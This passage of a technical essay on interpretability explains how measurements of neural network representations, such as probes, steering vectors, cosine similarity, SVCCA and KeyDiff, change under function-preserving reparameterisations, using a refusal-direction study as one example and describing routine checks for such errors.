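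An existing correction for stimulus effects subtracts from each table the part that the similarity of the raw inputs explains, but this does not help. When the inputs have the symmetry, that part is the same for every offset, so the difference between two tables remains. It is better to compare networks in a way that ignores the symmetry. On a finely sampled circle, for example, one could shift the stimuli for one network by every possible angle and keep the best match. This requires knowing the symmetry, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't see how to correct for one that nobody has identified.

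They do not consider the dependence a flaw in every study. If a researcher wants to know whether individual neurons line up with particular stimuli, the offset is part of the answer. The offset also matters if the task breaks the symmetry, for instance by giving upright images a special role.

### A direction whose meaning depends on the coordinates

The third case involves only a change in how the network is written. If $A$ is an invertible matrix and the next layer computes $Wh$, replacing the activations $h$ with $Ah$ and the weights $W$ with $WA^{-1}$ leaves the result unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu argue that a claim about a feature direction is incomplete until one specifies which of these changes it should still hold under.

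When $A$ maps the activations $h$ to $Ah$, how a list of numbers should change depends on how it is used. An experimenter adds a steering vector $v$ to the activations, so $v$ becomes $Av$. A probe $w$ reads the activations through the inner product $w \cdot h$, so $w$ must become $(A^{-1})^{\top} w$ to give the same reading. If $A$ doubles the first coordinate and leaves the others alone, the first entry of $v$ doubles and the first entry of $w$ halves.

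| | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activations $h$ | (3, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Steering vector $v$ | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Probe $w$ | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Reading $w \cdot h$ | 4 | 4 |
| Cosine between $v$ and $w$ | 1 | 0.8 |

A probe and a steering vector that look like the same feature in one coordinate system can look like different features in another, even though the network computes the same function in both. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that converts them all to zero. To treat a probe and a steering vector as the same feature, an analyst has to choose a way of measuring lengths and angles.

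Yao and colleagues' main example is a 2024 study of refusal in language models by Arditi and colleagues. That study computed a vector as the difference between two average activations and used it in two interventions. The first added the vector to the activations, so its length determined the size of the change. The second scaled the vector to length 1 and removed the activations' component along it, so only the line through the vector mattered. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues took them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues object that the two interventions concern different mathematical objects, and that the combined conclusion is stronger than either intervention supports.

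The difference in length alone is a fairly mild problem, since every nonzero vector determines a line in any coordinates. The removal step depends more seriously on the coordinates because it uses right angles. In the table, adding $v$ to $h$ gives $(4,2)$ in the old coordinates and $(8,2)$ in the new ones, which is the same point. Removing the component along $v$ gives $(1,-1)$ in the old coordinates, but the same calculation in the new ones gives $(0.8,-1.6)$, which corresponds to $(0.4,-1.6)$ in the old ones. This does not refute the refusal result, but it means that the second experiment assumes a geometry that the first does not need.

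Yao and colleagues propose that researchers state what kind of object they are studying, how they computed it, what they assert about it, and which changes of coordinates leave the assertion true. They apply this to common measurements, sorting each by the widest class of changes it survives:

| Changes of coordinates | Quantities that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | rank and span of centred activations, dimension of the overlap between subspaces |
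| Rotation or reflection, uniform scaling, plus a shift | cosine between two directions, leading principal components, CKA, nearest-neighbour agreement |
| Rotation or reflection, plus a shift | lengths, distances, steering strength, SAE reconstruction error |

The claim that a language model represents the months in calendar order around a closed loop belongs in the first row, because an invertible matrix turns a circle into an ellipse and keeps that order. The claim that neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart belongs in the second, because the matrix can change those angles.

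An analysis with several steps can be assumed to be unaffected only by transformations that leave every step's result unchanged, unless someone proves otherwise for the steps together. For instance, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same similarity between two networks when either network's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix. SVCCA, a popular variant, first discards the directions with little variance. Stretching the coordinates can change which directions those are, so SVCCA as a whole lacks the invariance of its CCA step.

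How much this matters in practice depends on which changes the architecture allows where the analyst reads the activations. The main activations of a transformer, to which each layer adds its output, pass through a normalisation step. For models with the common RMSNorm version, *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) explains that one can rotate these activations freely after absorbing some scaling factors into the neighbouring weights. Rotations preserve cosines, whereas a stretch like the one in the table would generally change the normalisation, and so the output. Angles measured there are therefore safer to rely on than the abstract argument suggests.

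Cosine similarity is less safe for comparing queries or keys, the vectors whose inner products determine attention. Doubling one coordinate of every key and halving the same coordinate of every query leaves every attention score unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two keys. For example, the keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have cosine 0, but doubling their first coordinate raises it to 0.6. Rotary position encoding, which many models use, restricts the allowed changes but still permits scaling different pairs of coordinates by different amounts.

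This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity to other keys. Two versions of a model that compute the same function could discard different tokens. As a replacement, Yao and colleagues suggest measuring how differently two keys $k$ and $k'$ affect attention. Their distance is equivalent to

$$d(k,k')^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(q\cdot k - q\cdot k')^2\big],$$

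where the average runs over the queries $q$. It depends only on attention scores, so no allowed change of coordinates affects it. Whether it would also choose better keys to discard is an empirical question that the mathematics does not answer. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works well, only that cosines explain why.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model people use. But they reply that this fact concerns those weights and the training that produced them, so anyone who wants to generalise has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs. This seems a reasonable compromise, because training may well favour some coordinates over others, and repeated runs would reveal it. They also answer the complaint that they merely rename familiar assumptions. For example, researchers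 disagree about whether right angles between concepts reflect what a model has learned, and they can investigate this once they state which inner product they assume.

### What a routine check can detect

Errors due to coordinates are the easiest to detect because the check requires no knowledge of the data. The analyst changes the coordinates, adjusts the weights, confirms that the outputs match, and repeats the measurement. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tests two small image classifiers this way. Their predictions stayed identical, but the cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both, an image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list), which corresponds to sharing about eight of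 the ten.

The check is fair only if the architecture allows the change. Cain inserted arbitrary invertible matrices before the final linear layer. If that layer's inputs come straight from a ReLU, Bökman and Kahl's theorem implies that adjusting the earlier weights can in general only reorder and rescale the neurons. In that case, some of the inserted matrices produce networks that training could never have found.

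Karasan tested a measurement on five language models, using only rotations that the architecture allows. The measurement estimates how many principal components of a text's activations stand out from noise. It shuffles each coordinate separately and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled data. Suppose all the variance, 4, lies along one direction. If that direction is the first coordinate, shuffling preserves its variance, so the component does not stand out. After a 45-degree rotation, each of two coordinates has variance 2. Shuffling destroys the correlation between them, so the noise level falls to about 2, and the component now counts because its variance is still 4.

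In Karasan's cleanest test, rotation changed 1,141 of 1,200 component counts but not the variances of the real components. The full procedure uses these counts to decide whether a retrieved text contains the evidence for an answer, and rotation changed a median of 26% of its decisions. Rerunning it with new random seeds changed none of 1,200 decisions, so an analyst who had checked only the seeds would have thought the method very stable.

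The same check applies to rankings of components by gradient size. If a model multiplies two weights, doubling one and halving the other preserves their product but doubles the gradient for the halved weight. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that such rescaling can produce any ranking of attention heads without changing the function, if the relevant gradients are nonzero.

It is also easy to detect that a latent space has been misread if the analyst knows the group. The analyst can encode several transformed copies of each object, then compare the distances between copies of the same object with the distances between different objects. This would expose the problem with molecules A and B. The check also works for ordinary networks, including those that learned a symmetry only approximately.

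For a stimulus symmetry, an analyst can see how much difference an offset alone could make by comparing a network with itself after shifting all the stimuli. But this check can pass when it should fail. With stimuli only at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, shifting by 90 degrees leaves the four-neuron network's table the same, even though another network with a different offset could have a very different table. Adding stimuli halfway between these four angles would reveal the problem.
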